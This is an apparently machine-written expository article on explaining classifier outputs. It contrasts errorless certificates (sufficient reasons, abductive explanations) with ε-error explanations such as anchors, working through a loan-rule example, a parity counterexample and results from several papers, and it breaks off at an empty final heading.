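# Errorless certificates for classifier outputs and how they differ from ε-error explanations

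## What does it mean to certify a classifier's output?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or deny. Many classifiers are now produced by machine learning, so nobody wrote their rules down. Even a developer who can inspect every number inside such a model may be unable to tell a rejected applicant why the application was denied. Explainable machine learning tries to supply such reasons, and much of the field deals with single decisions, where the aim is to identify what in a given input accounts for the output.

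One way to explain a classifier's output is to give a certificate, a list of facts about the input that were enough to determine the output. An applicant might learn that a clean record and a high income were enough, and that nothing else on the form could have changed the result. A strict certificate allows no exceptions, while a looser one allows a few, say one case in twenty. This difference affects how hard the list is to find and what a reader can safely conclude from it.

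### A loan rule with four features

Here, a classifier is a function f of n yes/no features, written 1 and 0, whose output is also 1 or 0. Yes/no features make the counting easy. Real data also contain numbers and categories, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) states the same definitions for features of any type.

Suppose a lender looks at four features: no past default (N), high income (I), a job (E) and a guarantor (G). The lender approves if N holds and, besides that, either I holds or both E and G do:

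f = N and (I or (E and G))

The instance, written x*, is the input whose output needs explaining. Suppose x* is an applicant who has all four features, so f(x*) = 1.

If we hold a set S of features at the values they have in the instance and let the others vary freely, each resulting input is a completion of S. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same way. The set {N, I} has four completions, because E and G can each take two values, and f outputs 1 on all four. {N, I} is therefore an errorless certificate, which is a set of the instance's features whose completions all get the same output as the instance.

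The features stay at the instance's own values, whatever these are. For an applicant with a past default, {N} alone is a certificate for the denial, since N = 0 settles the output. And every instance has at least one certificate, because the set of all n features has a single completion, namely the instance itself. Nobody learns anything from that one. Small certificates are better explanations because they cover more ground: {N, I} covers four of the sixteen possible applicants, the full set only one. (A certificate concerns what f outputs, of course, and not whether the loan is a good idea.)

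Hence the interest in size. In Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, the certificate complexity of f at x* is the number of features in the smallest errorless certificate:

C(f, x*) = the smallest |S| such that f(y) = f(x*) for every y that agrees with x* on S

The certificate complexity of f as a whole, C(f), is the largest value of C(f, x) over all instances x. It is the value for the instance that is hardest to explain briefly. For the loan rule, the sixteen applicants fall into four groups.

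| Applicants | Number | Output | Smallest certificate | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | 8 | deny | {N} | 1 |
| No default, high income | 4 | approve | {N, I} | 2 |
| No default, low income, job and guarantor | 1 | approve | {N, E, G} | 3 |
| No default, low income, job or guarantor missing | 3 | deny | {I, E} or {I, G} | 2 |

So C(f) = 3 because a single applicant needs a certificate of size 3. For the applicant with all four features, C(f, x*) = 2, because no single feature is enough to certify the output, but {N, I} is.

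### Smallest and minimal certificates

The applicant with all four features has another certificate, {N, E, G}. It is larger than {N, I}, but every feature in it is needed. If N is dropped, the classifier denies a completion with a past default. If either E or G is dropped, it denies a completion with low income. A certificate is minimal if removing any single feature leaves a set that is no longer a certificate. Every smallest certificate is minimal, but {N, E, G} is minimal without being the smallest.

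The difference matters because minimal certificates are much easier to find. One way is to start with all the features of the instance, try dropping them one at a time, and put a feature back only if the set without it is no longer a certificate. One pass is enough, because a feature that can't be dropped from a certificate can't be dropped from any smaller certificate inside it either. For the applicant, suppose we try the four features in the order N, I, E, G. N has to stay. I can be dropped because {N, E, G} still suffices, but then neither E nor G can be, so the result is {N, E, G}. If we try E and G first, we can drop both, which leaves {N, I}. The result depends on the order in which we try the features, and nothing in the procedure shows when a shorter certificate exists.

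Real classifiers have far more minimal certificates than this. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) trained a model to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 minimal certificates. The two shortest each fixed nine of the 16 votes, a fairly long explanation for a small model.

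This is also why it is useful to distinguish C(f) from C(f, x*). Blanc and colleagues require an algorithm to return a certificate of at most k features, where k bounds C(f), not C(f, x*). With k = 3 for the loan rule, the algorithm may return {N, E, G} for the applicant with all four features, even though {N, I} is a smaller certificate.

The loan rule is monotone, which means that changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn the output from 1 to 0. People often expect this of a lending model. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, give the example of an applicant who gets a loan without a high income and who should not lose it when the income rises. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Certification with an NP oracle*, point out that every minimal certificate in a monotone classifier has at most C(f) features, so the drop-one-and-test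 procedure always stays within that bound. Without monotonicity, the procedure can return a much larger certificate. For some functions, C(f) grows only like the logarithm of n, while some instance has a minimal certificate whose size grows in proportion to n.

### Allowing a few exceptions

Now relax the demand on completions. Fix a distribution D over inputs, which says how much weight each completion gets. A set S is an ε-error certificate for f's output at x* if

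Pr [ f(y) ≠ f(x*) given that y agrees with x* on S ] ≤ ε, with y drawn from D.

In words: among the completions of S, those with a different output make up at most a fraction ε of the weight.

If all completions have equal weight, then for the earlier applicant with all four features, the set {N} has error 3/8, because the lender denies three of its eight completions, those with a low income that lack a job, a guarantor or both. The set {N, E} has error 1/4, because only one of its four completions is denied, the one with a low income and no guarantor. Neither set is therefore an errorless certificate. Whether {N, E} is an acceptable ε-error certificate depends on the tolerance and on D. If nine applicants in ten have a high income and half have a guarantor, independently of everything else, the error of {N, E} is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the set passes at a tolerance of one in twenty. The lender's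 rule has not changed, and an applicant with a clean record, a job, a low income and no guarantor is still denied.

An errorless certificate holds under every distribution D, because no completion makes it fail. But zero error under a particular D guarantees an errorless certificate only if D gives every completion positive probability.

Exactness can also be lost because "for every input" may refer either to every completion of one certificate or to every instance that somebody wants explained. Suppose a crude procedure answers {N} for any applicant with a past default and {N, I} for everybody else. It returns an errorless certificate for twelve of the sixteen applicants. For the three with a clean record who are denied, {N, I} has error 1/4. For the one whom the lender approves because of a job and a guarantor, the error is 3/4, because most people with the same record and income get the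 opposite decision. A guarantee that covers "most instances" permits such a failure if these applicants are rare.

Blanc and colleagues distinguish errorless certificates from ε-error certificates when they compare their algorithm with an earlier one. The earlier algorithm was guaranteed to find only ε-error certificates, and only for most instances. In what they call the errorless setting, the algorithm must return an errorless certificate for every instance it receives. Their algorithm's random choices can make it fail, but the chance of this is small for every instance.

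### Queries, or the model itself

Whoever wants a certificate also needs access to f. An outside auditor might have query access, which means they can submit invented applications to the lender's system and see the decisions, but not the rule. The lender's own staff can read the rule or, if it is a machine-learned model, the model's full description.

Someone with query access can confirm that {N, I} is a certificate by submitting all four completions and checking that each is approved. This method does not scale, because a set S leaves 2^(n − |S|) completions. Fixing ten of 100 features leaves 2^90, or about 10^27. Someone who can read the loan rule needs no queries, because the formula is true whenever N and I hold, whatever the values of E and G. Nobody can do this by eye for a large model, so the check is done by a verifier, a program that reads a model and either proves a statement about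 all inputs in a region or finds a counterexample.

Results about certificates depend heavily on what access to the function they assume. *The Query Complexity of Certification* counts queries to a function that the algorithm cannot inspect, while *Certification with an NP oracle* gives the algorithm a description of the function from the start.

### Origins and names

The idea is older than explainable machine learning and appears in *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts that paper among the key works that gave rise to the mathematical study of learning algorithms. Valiant studied when a program can learn a logical rule from examples. His program could ask an oracle about inputs with some variables left undetermined, and the oracle answered yes only if every completion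 made the rule true. To extract one piece of the unknown rule, the program took a positive example and dropped its variables one at a time, asking the oracle after each attempt. The same procedure led to {N, E, G} above.

An oracle for partly specified inputs is a strong assumption, but Angluin (1988) showed in *Queries and Concept Learning* that ordinary queries work just as well for monotone formulas. To test whether {N, I} guarantees approval, we can submit an applicant who has only N and I. If this applicant gets the loan, then by monotonicity so does every other applicant who has both. Reducing an example to a minimal certificate then takes at most n queries.

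Trimming leaves what logicians call a prime implicant, a combination of values that forces a formula to be true and no longer does so if any value is removed. The loan rule has two, "N and I" and "N and E and G". Prime implicants are defined for the classifier as a whole, but an explanation must also fit the instance, as *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) makes explicit. So only the longer one can explain the approval of an applicant with a low income. The prime implicants of "not f" explain denials in the same way.

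Researchers in explainable machine learning arrived at this object several times within a few years. Shih and colleagues defined prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, started from abduction, which looks for hypotheses from which an observation would follow. Here the observation is the model's prediction, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the background theory is the model itself, encoded as constraints. Their algorithm for finding a minimal explanation is again Valiant's loop, with a constraint solver in place of his oracle. Darwiche and Hirth added the term "sufficient reason" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, confirm that sufficient reasons, PI-explanations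 and abductive explanations correspond to one another.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) wanted short if-then rules for any black-box model, whether or not anyone could write it out as constraints. An anchor is a rule that holds for the instance and under which the prediction stays the same with probability at least τ. They set τ to 0.95, a tolerance of ε = 0.05, and estimated the probability by sampling. In one example, a credit score of 649 or less anchors a loan model's prediction of "bad loan". Shih and colleagues described anchors as a probabilistic extension of PI-explanations.

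Most of the remaining confusion is about minimality. Strictly, an abductive explanation must be minimal, and Ignatiev and colleagues use "weak abductive explanation" for one that need not be. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses "minimum-size abductive explanation" only for one with the fewest features.

| Name | Minimality | Completions with a different output |
|---|---|---|
| Errorless (exact, zero-error) certificate; weak abductive explanation | not required | none |
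| PI-explanation; sufficient reason; abductive explanation | no single feature can go | none |
| Minimum-size abductive explanation | fewest features possible | none |
| ε-error certificate; anchor | not required | up to a fraction ε |

Many writers use these terms more loosely than the table does, calling any errorless certificate a "sufficient reason" or "abductive explanation" whether or not it is minimal. This does little harm, since removing unnecessary features from a certificate makes it minimal. Confusing an anchor with a sufficient reason is more serious. Blanc and colleagues mention both terms as common names for certificates in *Certification with an NP oracle*, but the model may give a different answer on some completions of an anchor, and dropping features from the anchor will not remove those completions.

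## What does an ε-error explanation promise, and what does it leave open?

An ε-error certificate allows the classifier's output to differ on a small fraction of completions. The strength of this guarantee depends on the size of the fraction, the distribution that weights the completions, and whether it holds for every instance or only for most. The anchors method controls the fraction but not the length of the rule. An algorithm from 2021 also bounds the length, but it can fail on some instances.

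### How the anchors method builds a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues assume query access to the model and a program that generates completions. For tabular data, the program keeps the features in the rule and fills in the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For text, it keeps the chosen words and replaces others with similar words of the same part of speech. The program therefore determines the distribution D.

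A rule's precision is the probability that a random completion gets the same output as the instance, or one minus the error. Its coverage is the probability that the rule applies to a random input from D. Among rules that are precise enough, the method gives priority to those with high coverage, because the reader learns about more cases from them.

In its simplest form the search is greedy:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
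2. List every rule that adds one more feature of the instance to the current rule.
3. Estimate the precision of each candidate by generating completions and querying the model on them.
4. Make the candidate with the highest estimate the current rule.
5. Stop if the samples show with enough confidence that its precision is at least τ. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In the loan example, f = N and (I or (E and G)), and the applicant has all four features. Suppose that 80% of applicants have no past default, 95% have a high income, half have a job and half have a guarantor, all independently. N is the best single feature. Its precision is 96.25%, because the lender rejects the 3.75% of applicants with no past default who have a low income and lack a job, a guarantor or both. This precision exceeds τ = 0.95, so the search stops with the anchor "no past default", which has a coverage of 80%. The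 smallest errorless certificate, {N, I}, has two features and a slightly lower coverage of 76%, but it has no exceptions.

Estimating every candidate precisely would take many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid most of these queries by sampling, at each step, only for the candidate with the best average so far and the other candidate that could still turn out to be better. They also keep ten rules at a time instead of one, because a greedy search can't undo a bad choice. Their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute.

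The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the anchor's precision is at least τ. Here τ is the minimum probability that a random completion of the anchor keeps the classifier's output, and δ, set to 0.05 in the paper, limits the probability that an unrepresentative sample leads the method to accept an anchor with precision below τ.

This guarantee doesn't limit the rule's length. For one person with a predicted 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine of the 12 features. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input, though Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely and suggest raising τ if it happens. Errorless certificates can't conflict in this way, because the classifier would have to give the same input both outputs.

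### The user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. Their 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. One model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and another whether a released prisoner would be re-arrested. For each model, the participants looked at ten predictions and then guessed the model's output on ten new cases. They guessed on ten more after seeing one explanation, and on another ten after seeing a second.

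The explanations were anchors for one of the two models and came from LIME for the other. LIME is an earlier method by the same researchers that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. Participants also predicted another model's answers to 20 questions about pictures, before and after seeing explanations. In every task they could choose "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only when they were very confident.

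The table shows the results for participants who had seen no explanation and for participants who had seen one. Precision is the percentage of guesses that were right, and "answered" is the percentage of cases in which participants guessed.

| Task | Precision: none | LIME | Anchor | Answered: none | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
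| Re-arrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Picture 1 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Picture 2 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

With anchors, people guessed less often and were usually right when they did. Each guess also took a third to two-thirds as long as with LIME. But LIME did just as well on re-arrest after one explanation, and on income, precision with anchors fell to 87.4% after the second explanation, slightly below LIME's 89.9%. Still, 21 of the 26 people preferred anchors.

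In a separate test without human participants, Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to held-out data for nine combinations of dataset and model. The anchors predicted the output correctly in 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases they covered, so the 95% threshold roughly held on new data. But the average anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of the data, depending on the combination.

This is decent evidence that short rules with clear conditions are easier to use than lists of weights, although the group was small and knew machine learning. Nobody in the study saw an errorless certificate, so we can't tell from it whether removing the last 5% of exceptions would help readers.

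### A model on which greedy search fails

The anchors method can return long rules even when a very short one exists. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) shows this with the parity of two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

Suppose a form has 100 boxes, and software accepts the form if exactly one of "applying alone" and "applying jointly" is ticked. For any form, these two boxes are an errorless certificate. Now suppose every box is equally likely to be ticked or unticked. If we fix only "applying alone", or only one of the 98 irrelevant boxes, the form is still equally likely to be accepted or rejected. All 100 candidates have a precision of exactly 1/2, so the search can't use precision to choose between them. It keeps adding boxes until it happens to pick one of the two that matter, and adding the other then raises the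 precision from 1/2 to 1. In the worst case, the rule includes all 98 irrelevant boxes. If the search breaks ties at random, the rule includes about 33 of them on average.

The long rule is correct, with a precision of 1, but it is a very poor explanation. Dropping the unneeded boxes afterwards would fix this example, but the anchors method has no such step. Blanc, Lange and Tan note that keeping several rules at once also fails on similar functions.

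### A decision tree that nobody builds in full

Their own algorithm uses decision trees. A decision tree checks the value of one feature, branches on the result, and repeats this with other features until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The depth of the tree is the largest number of checks on any path. The features on an instance's path are an errorless certificate for the tree's output, because every completion follows the same path to the same leaf.

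This suggests a way to explain any model f. We find a decision tree T that agrees with f on nearly all inputs, and the explanation for an instance is its path through T. Researchers had tried this before, but complex models need enormous trees. A tree of depth 30 can have 2^30 leaves, about a billion, though the path of a single instance has at most 30 questions. Blanc, Lange and Tan therefore learn the tree implicitly, which means their algorithm can work out any part of it on request without building the rest.

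To do this, it needs a rule for choosing the question at each point. Precision is a poor guide, as the form with 100 boxes shows, so they use noise sensitivity. Draw a random input x, then redraw each of its features with probability p to get x′. The noise sensitivity of f is the probability that the output changes:

NS_p(f) = Pr [ f(x) ≠ f(x′) ]

The noise-stabilising score of feature i is the amount by which fixing i reduces this, averaged over its two values:

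Score(i) = NS_p(f) − ½ [ NS_p(f with i = 0) + NS_p(f with i = 1) ]

In the form example, suppose p = 0.1. Redrawing a box changes it half the time, so each box flips with probability 0.05. The output changes if exactly one of the two relevant boxes flips, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. If we fix one of them, the output changes only if the other flips, which has probability 0.05. Each relevant box scores 0.095 − 0.05 = 0.045, and each irrelevant box scores 0. The score is enough to identify the relevant boxes immediately, even though fixing either one alone doesn't improve precision.

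For an instance x*, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of features.
2. Use queries to estimate the score of every remaining feature, with the features in the set held at their values in x*.
3. Add the feature with the highest score, or close to the highest.
4. Repeat until the set has k features, where k is the depth of the tree.
5. Generate random completions of the set to test whether its error is at most ε. If it passes, return the set; otherwise, report failure.

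The first feature tested is the same for every instance, and two instances follow the same path through the tree until it reaches a feature on which they differ. All explanations therefore come from one tree that approximates the whole model. Blanc, Lange and Tan see this as an advantage over methods that explain each instance from scratch.

### Where ε and δ enter the proof

The guarantee is that, for an instance chosen uniformly at random, the algorithm finds an ε-error certificate with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the δ in the anchors method, which covers only bad luck in the sampling, this δ also allows the algorithm to fail on a fraction of the instances.

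The proof requires a tree that disagrees with f on at most εδ/2 of all inputs. With ε = δ = 0.05, this is 0.125%, forty times stricter than the 5% error we accept in a certificate. The bound is stricter because disagreements can cluster, so a tree that is almost perfect overall may still be wrong about a large part of the inputs at one leaf.

Any completion y of the path of x* reaches the same leaf as x*, so T(y) = T(x*). Therefore y can be an exception, with f(y) ≠ f(x*), only if T differs from f on y or on x*.

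T is wrong about x* for at most 0.125% of instances, and we count all of these as failures. For any other instance, the certificate's error is the fraction of inputs at its leaf on which T and f disagree. Averaged over all inputs, this fraction is at most 0.125%. By Markov's inequality, leaves where it exceeds 5% hold at most 0.125%/5% = 2.5% of all inputs, since otherwise these leaves alone would raise the average above 0.125%. The failures therefore total at most 2.625% of instances, well below the allowed δ = 5%. In general, the total is at most δ/2 + εδ/2, which never exceeds δ. Blanc, Lange and Tan divide the error slightly differently and also get δ.

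The test in step 5 takes a constant times log(1/δ)/ε² queries, where log(1/δ)/ε² is about 1,200 here. The test is worth running because it usually makes the algorithm report its failures instead of returning a bad certificate.

### From short certificates to shallow trees

All this is useful only if a shallow tree can approximate f. Blanc, Lange and Tan relate the tree's depth to the average certificate complexity, the mean of C(f, x) over all instances. For the loan rule, the mean is 25/16, or about 1.6, while the maximum is 3.

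A shallow tree implies short certificates, since every path from its root to a leaf is one. The less obvious converse is that if most instances have short certificates, some shallow tree is right on most inputs. Gábor Tardos conjectured this in 1989, and Clifford Smyth proved it in 2002. Without Smyth's theorem, the certificates of different instances might have had too little in common for any shallow tree to find them all.

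Let c be the average certificate complexity. By Markov's inequality again, all but a fraction ε³/30 of instances have a certificate of at most 30c/ε³ features. Smyth's theorem then gives a tree with error at most ε and depth of order c²/ε⁹. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this tree, but Blanc, Lange and Tan had shown in earlier work that a tree built greedily with the noise-stabilising score has error of the same order and is at most polynomially deeper. They run the argument with εδ in place of ε because the tree's error has to be that small.

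The length of the certificates is therefore polynomial in c, 1/ε and 1/δ and doesn't depend on the number of features. This is consistent with the known hardness results for the smallest ε-error certificate, because the algorithm may fail on some instances and its length bound refers to an average.

However, the bound is too large to be useful in practice. With ε = δ = 0.05, the factor 1/(εδ)⁹ is 400⁹, or about 10^23, and the step to the greedy tree then cubes it, giving more than 10^70 features. For any real model, even the trivial certificate that fixes every feature satisfies this bound. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but Blanc, Lange and Tan report no experiments. *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers by Implicitly Learning Decision Trees* (Lange, 2025) presents the certificate algorithm again and adds an algorithm for finding a counterfactual, the nearest input with a different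 output.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc and colleagues contrast the errorless setting with this algorithm, whose certificates have exceptions and which covers only most instances. They add that even for someone who can accept both errors, measuring them under the uniform distribution is a significant shortcoming. The 2021 paper also names this as the main limitation.

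Failure on some instances is the least serious of these problems, because step 5 usually detects it. An applicant may get no explanation, but is unlikely to get one whose error exceeds the stated tolerance.

The uniform distribution is a bigger problem, because real inputs aren't distributed like coin flips. With 30 yes/no features there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs, and 0.125% of them is 1.3 million. The tree could be wrong about every one of a lender's 100,000 customers, and the theorem would still hold. Many of the other inputs can't exist. Suppose a form records one of four employment types as four yes/no features, exactly one of which is 1. Only four of the 16 combinations make sense. With ten such questions, only about one uniform input in a million describes a possible person, so we can infer very little about errors on people from a 5% error over such inputs.

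Blanc and colleagues compare the two guarantees to three increasingly hard tasks in learning theory, where a program tries to reconstruct an unknown function. In uniform-distribution learning, the reconstruction has to be right on most inputs when all inputs are equally likely. In distribution-free learning, it has to be right on most inputs under whatever distribution the examples come from. In exact learning, it has to be right on every input. The 2021 algorithm is like uniform-distribution learning and errorless certification is like exact learning, so a method could improve greatly on the 2021 guarantee by working for any distribution and still not be errorless.

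The 2021 algorithm can be run until its certificate has zero error, but Blanc and colleagues point out that for some monotone functions with small certificates, this requires adding all n features. The algorithm scores features by how much they matter on average over the remaining inputs, and the highest-scoring features may not be the ones that determine the output for the given instance.

### Later methods with guarantees

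Later methods for models with query access all still allow some form of error, but several improve on earlier methods in the distributions or the range of instances they handle.

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, let the user choose the distribution and a size limit k. They draw inputs from the distribution, query the model on them, and give the results to a constraint solver. The solver looks for at most k features of the instance that make a good rule. The rule predicts the instance's output for inputs that match the instance on those features, and the opposite output for all others. With 60 features, k = 5 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 19,300 samples are enough for the solver's rule to come within ε of the best such rule, with probability at least 1 − δ.

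This removes the uniform distribution from the theorem, but the guarantee for explanations holds only on average over random instances. Even that guarantee needs some care, because the proof fixes one rule while the instance varies, but the method learns a new rule for each instance.

The experiments used neural networks trained on 25 tabular datasets, with rules of up to five features and uniformly random completions. The average error was below 20% on 20 datasets, but it was 5% or less on only three. Anchors did far worse, with errors between 28% and 97%. Koriche and colleagues note that this is partly because the anchors software sometimes returned a rule that predicts the wrong output for the instance itself. Such a rule isn't an anchor by the original definition, so the comparison probably understates what anchors can do. The anchors software took less than a second, while the solver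 often used its full minute.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) takes its distribution from real data. Its method uses importance scores from an existing explainer and keeps the features that score at or above a threshold, which it sets from a collection of earlier predictions. For a new image from the same source, the probability of leaving out a feature whose omission changes the prediction is then at most ε. This distribution is more relevant than the uniform one, but the guarantee is still for a random image, not for any particular one.

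*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) looks for a single set of at most k features that explains the whole model. To score a set, it draws a random input, keeps that input's values on the set, redraws the other features at random, and measures how often the output stays the same. Its algorithm finds a set within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. It works for any distribution in which the features are independent and every value has positive probability.

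A good average can hide a large error on an individual instance. For the loan rule with all applicants equally likely, the set {N, I} scores 90.6%, but its error is 3/4 for the applicant whom the lender approves because of a job and a guarantor.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) instead give a guarantee for every fixed instance. They measure error in a neighbourhood of the instance, where each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)) for a σ chosen by the user. At σ = 0 this is the uniform distribution, and at σ = 1 about 27% of the features change on average. Their explanation is a weighted sum of at most k features that exactly matches the model's output at the instance.

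They first measure how badly the weighted sum fits the model over the whole neighbourhood, on a scale where a completely wrong output counts as 1. Inputs that agree with the instance on the k chosen features make up at least a fraction (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of the neighbourhood. Even if all the misfit fell on these inputs, it could be concentrated there only so much, which gives

error of the explanation ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × misfit over the neighbourhood

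The same argument works if we ignore the weights and keep only the set of features, so the bound also applies to ε-error certificates. For k = 5, the factor is 32 under the uniform distribution, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

This narrows two of the gaps, since the bound holds for any instance we name and the user can replace the uniform distribution with a more local one. But the features still vary independently, so the neighbourhood can contain impossible people, such as someone with two employment types at once. The bound for each instance also depends on how well a short weighted sum fits the model, whereas the 2021 theorem guarantees an error of at most ε for most instances. Koriche and colleagues therefore call the two guarantees complementary.

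In the paper's tests on eight classification datasets, with k = 5 and σ = 1, the average misfit was between 0.10 and 0.23. Multiplying by 4.8 gives an error bound of about 50% at best, which is no better than a coin flip. The measured errors were much lower, from 0.7% to 22.5% with an exact solver, and were lower than LIME's on all eight datasets.

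## Must an errorless explanation be longer?

Every errorless certificate is also an ε-error certificate, so the smallest errorless certificate can't be shorter than the smallest ε-error one, though the two can be the same length. In the loan example, f = N and (I or (E and G)), a past default alone certifies a denial. If all inputs are equally likely, a tolerance of 5% doesn't let us drop it, because predicting denial for everyone would be wrong for 5 of the 16 possible applicants. For other classifiers, the difference in length can be as large as the number of features.

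### An extreme case with ten features

Suppose a program f compares a received ten-bit message with the original. It outputs 1 if exactly one bit is wrong and 0 otherwise. The features are the ten received bits, and the instance x* is the original message, so f(x*) = 0. The program outputs 1 for the ten messages that differ from x* in a single bit.

The only errorless certificate for x* contains all ten bits, because any bit we leave free could be the single wrong one. But only 10 of the 1,024 possible messages get the output 1, so if all messages are equally likely, the empty set, which fixes no bits, has an error of just under 1%. Blanc and colleagues (2021) mention a similar case, in which one feature gives an error of 0.01 and only the full set gives zero error.

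If we fix s bits at their correct values, 2^(10 − s) completions remain, and 10 − s of them have exactly one wrong bit. So

error = (10 − s) / 2^(10 − s)

| Bits fixed | Exceptions | Completions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 512 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 15.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
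| 8 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Each bit we fix removes one exception but halves the number of completions, so the error rises to 50% and drops to zero only when we fix the last bit. At a tolerance of 5%, fixing up to two bits gives an acceptable explanation, but fixing three to nine does not. Adding a true fact to an acceptable explanation can therefore make it unacceptable, which never happens with errorless certificates. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites this as a reason why even minimal ε-error certificates are hard to compute.

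The same program is easy to explain on most other messages. If a message has two or more wrong bits, fixing any two of them guarantees the output 0. This covers 1,013 of the 1,024 messages, so the average certificate complexity is only about 2.1, although C(f) = 10. The ten messages with exactly one wrong bit, which are the nearest neighbours of x*, also need all ten bits. A 5% tolerance shortens the explanation of x* by ten features but doesn't shorten theirs, because leaving any bit free gives at least half of the completions a different output.

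### Lengths on real classifiers

In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in length on decision trees trained on seven public datasets. For up to 500 instances per dataset, they computed the smallest set of features that keeps the tree's output on all completions, and the smallest sets that keep it on at least 95% and at least 90% of completions, counting all completions equally. The table gives the average sizes, along with the number of tests on the instance's path through the tree.

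| Dataset | Tests on path | No exceptions | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Dermatology | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Letter (letter recognition) | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean (plant diseases) | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Spambase (spam) | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

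On spambase, tolerating 5% exceptions halves the explanation's length. On the other six datasets it saves less than one feature on average, and on soybean it saves nothing. On five of the seven datasets, cutting the full path down to the smallest errorless certificate saves more than the 5% tolerance does, although a path can test the same feature twice, which slightly exaggerates the saving from the full path.

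The savings are small because precision tends to fall in large steps. On the letter dataset, explanations required to reach 95% precision averaged 99.6%, because any smaller set would have fallen below 95%.

Izza and colleagues also ran the anchors software on the same trees, with its default threshold of 95%. Even when it sampled completions uniformly, its rules were longer on average than the smallest errorless certificates on six of the seven datasets. On spambase, the rules averaged 28 features and the certificates 7.4. The rules' average precision was also below 95% on six datasets. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the anchors software can only query the tree, while the other method can read it directly. Still, allowing errors shortens an explanation only if the search can find the short sets of features.

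Tolerance helps more with naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a score for each feature and choose the class with the higher total. Izza and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, tested these classifiers on ten datasets, with up to 200 instances each. The errorless explanations were already short on six datasets, with averages between 4.2 and 6.8 features, but averaged more than ten on the other four. When an explanation had more than seven features, the researchers dropped features one at a time as long as the precision stayed at 95% or more.

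| Dataset | No exceptions | At least 95% | Average precision | Explanations with at most seven features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agaricus | 10.3 | 5.3 | 96.6% | 92% |
| Chess | 12.1 | 5.5 | 97.9% | 64% |
| Kr-vs-kp | 12.2 | 6.0 | 97.9% | 64% |
| Mushroom | 10.7 | 5.1 | 96.5% | 90% |

On these four datasets, tolerating some error cuts the average explanation length roughly in half. The datasets cover only two subjects, mushrooms and chess endgames, so the evidence is narrower than the number of datasets suggests. About a third of the explanations on the chess data still had more than seven features.

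Both studies include the kr-vs-kp dataset. Errorless explanations average 4.8 features for the decision tree and 12.2 for the naive Bayes classifier, which was also less accurate on its training data (88%, against 100% for the tree). The studies may not have explained the same instances, but the gap is large. For this dataset, switching to the tree would shorten explanations more than accepting exceptions from naive Bayes would.

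Length is a bigger problem for models with many inputs. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, note that exact explanations often contain up to 65–75% of all features. For an image of 1,024 pixels, that could mean listing 600 or 700 pixels. Bassan and colleagues (2026) report the common criticism that exact explanations can become too large or uninformative because they must hold over the whole input space.

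### How many conditions can a reader handle?

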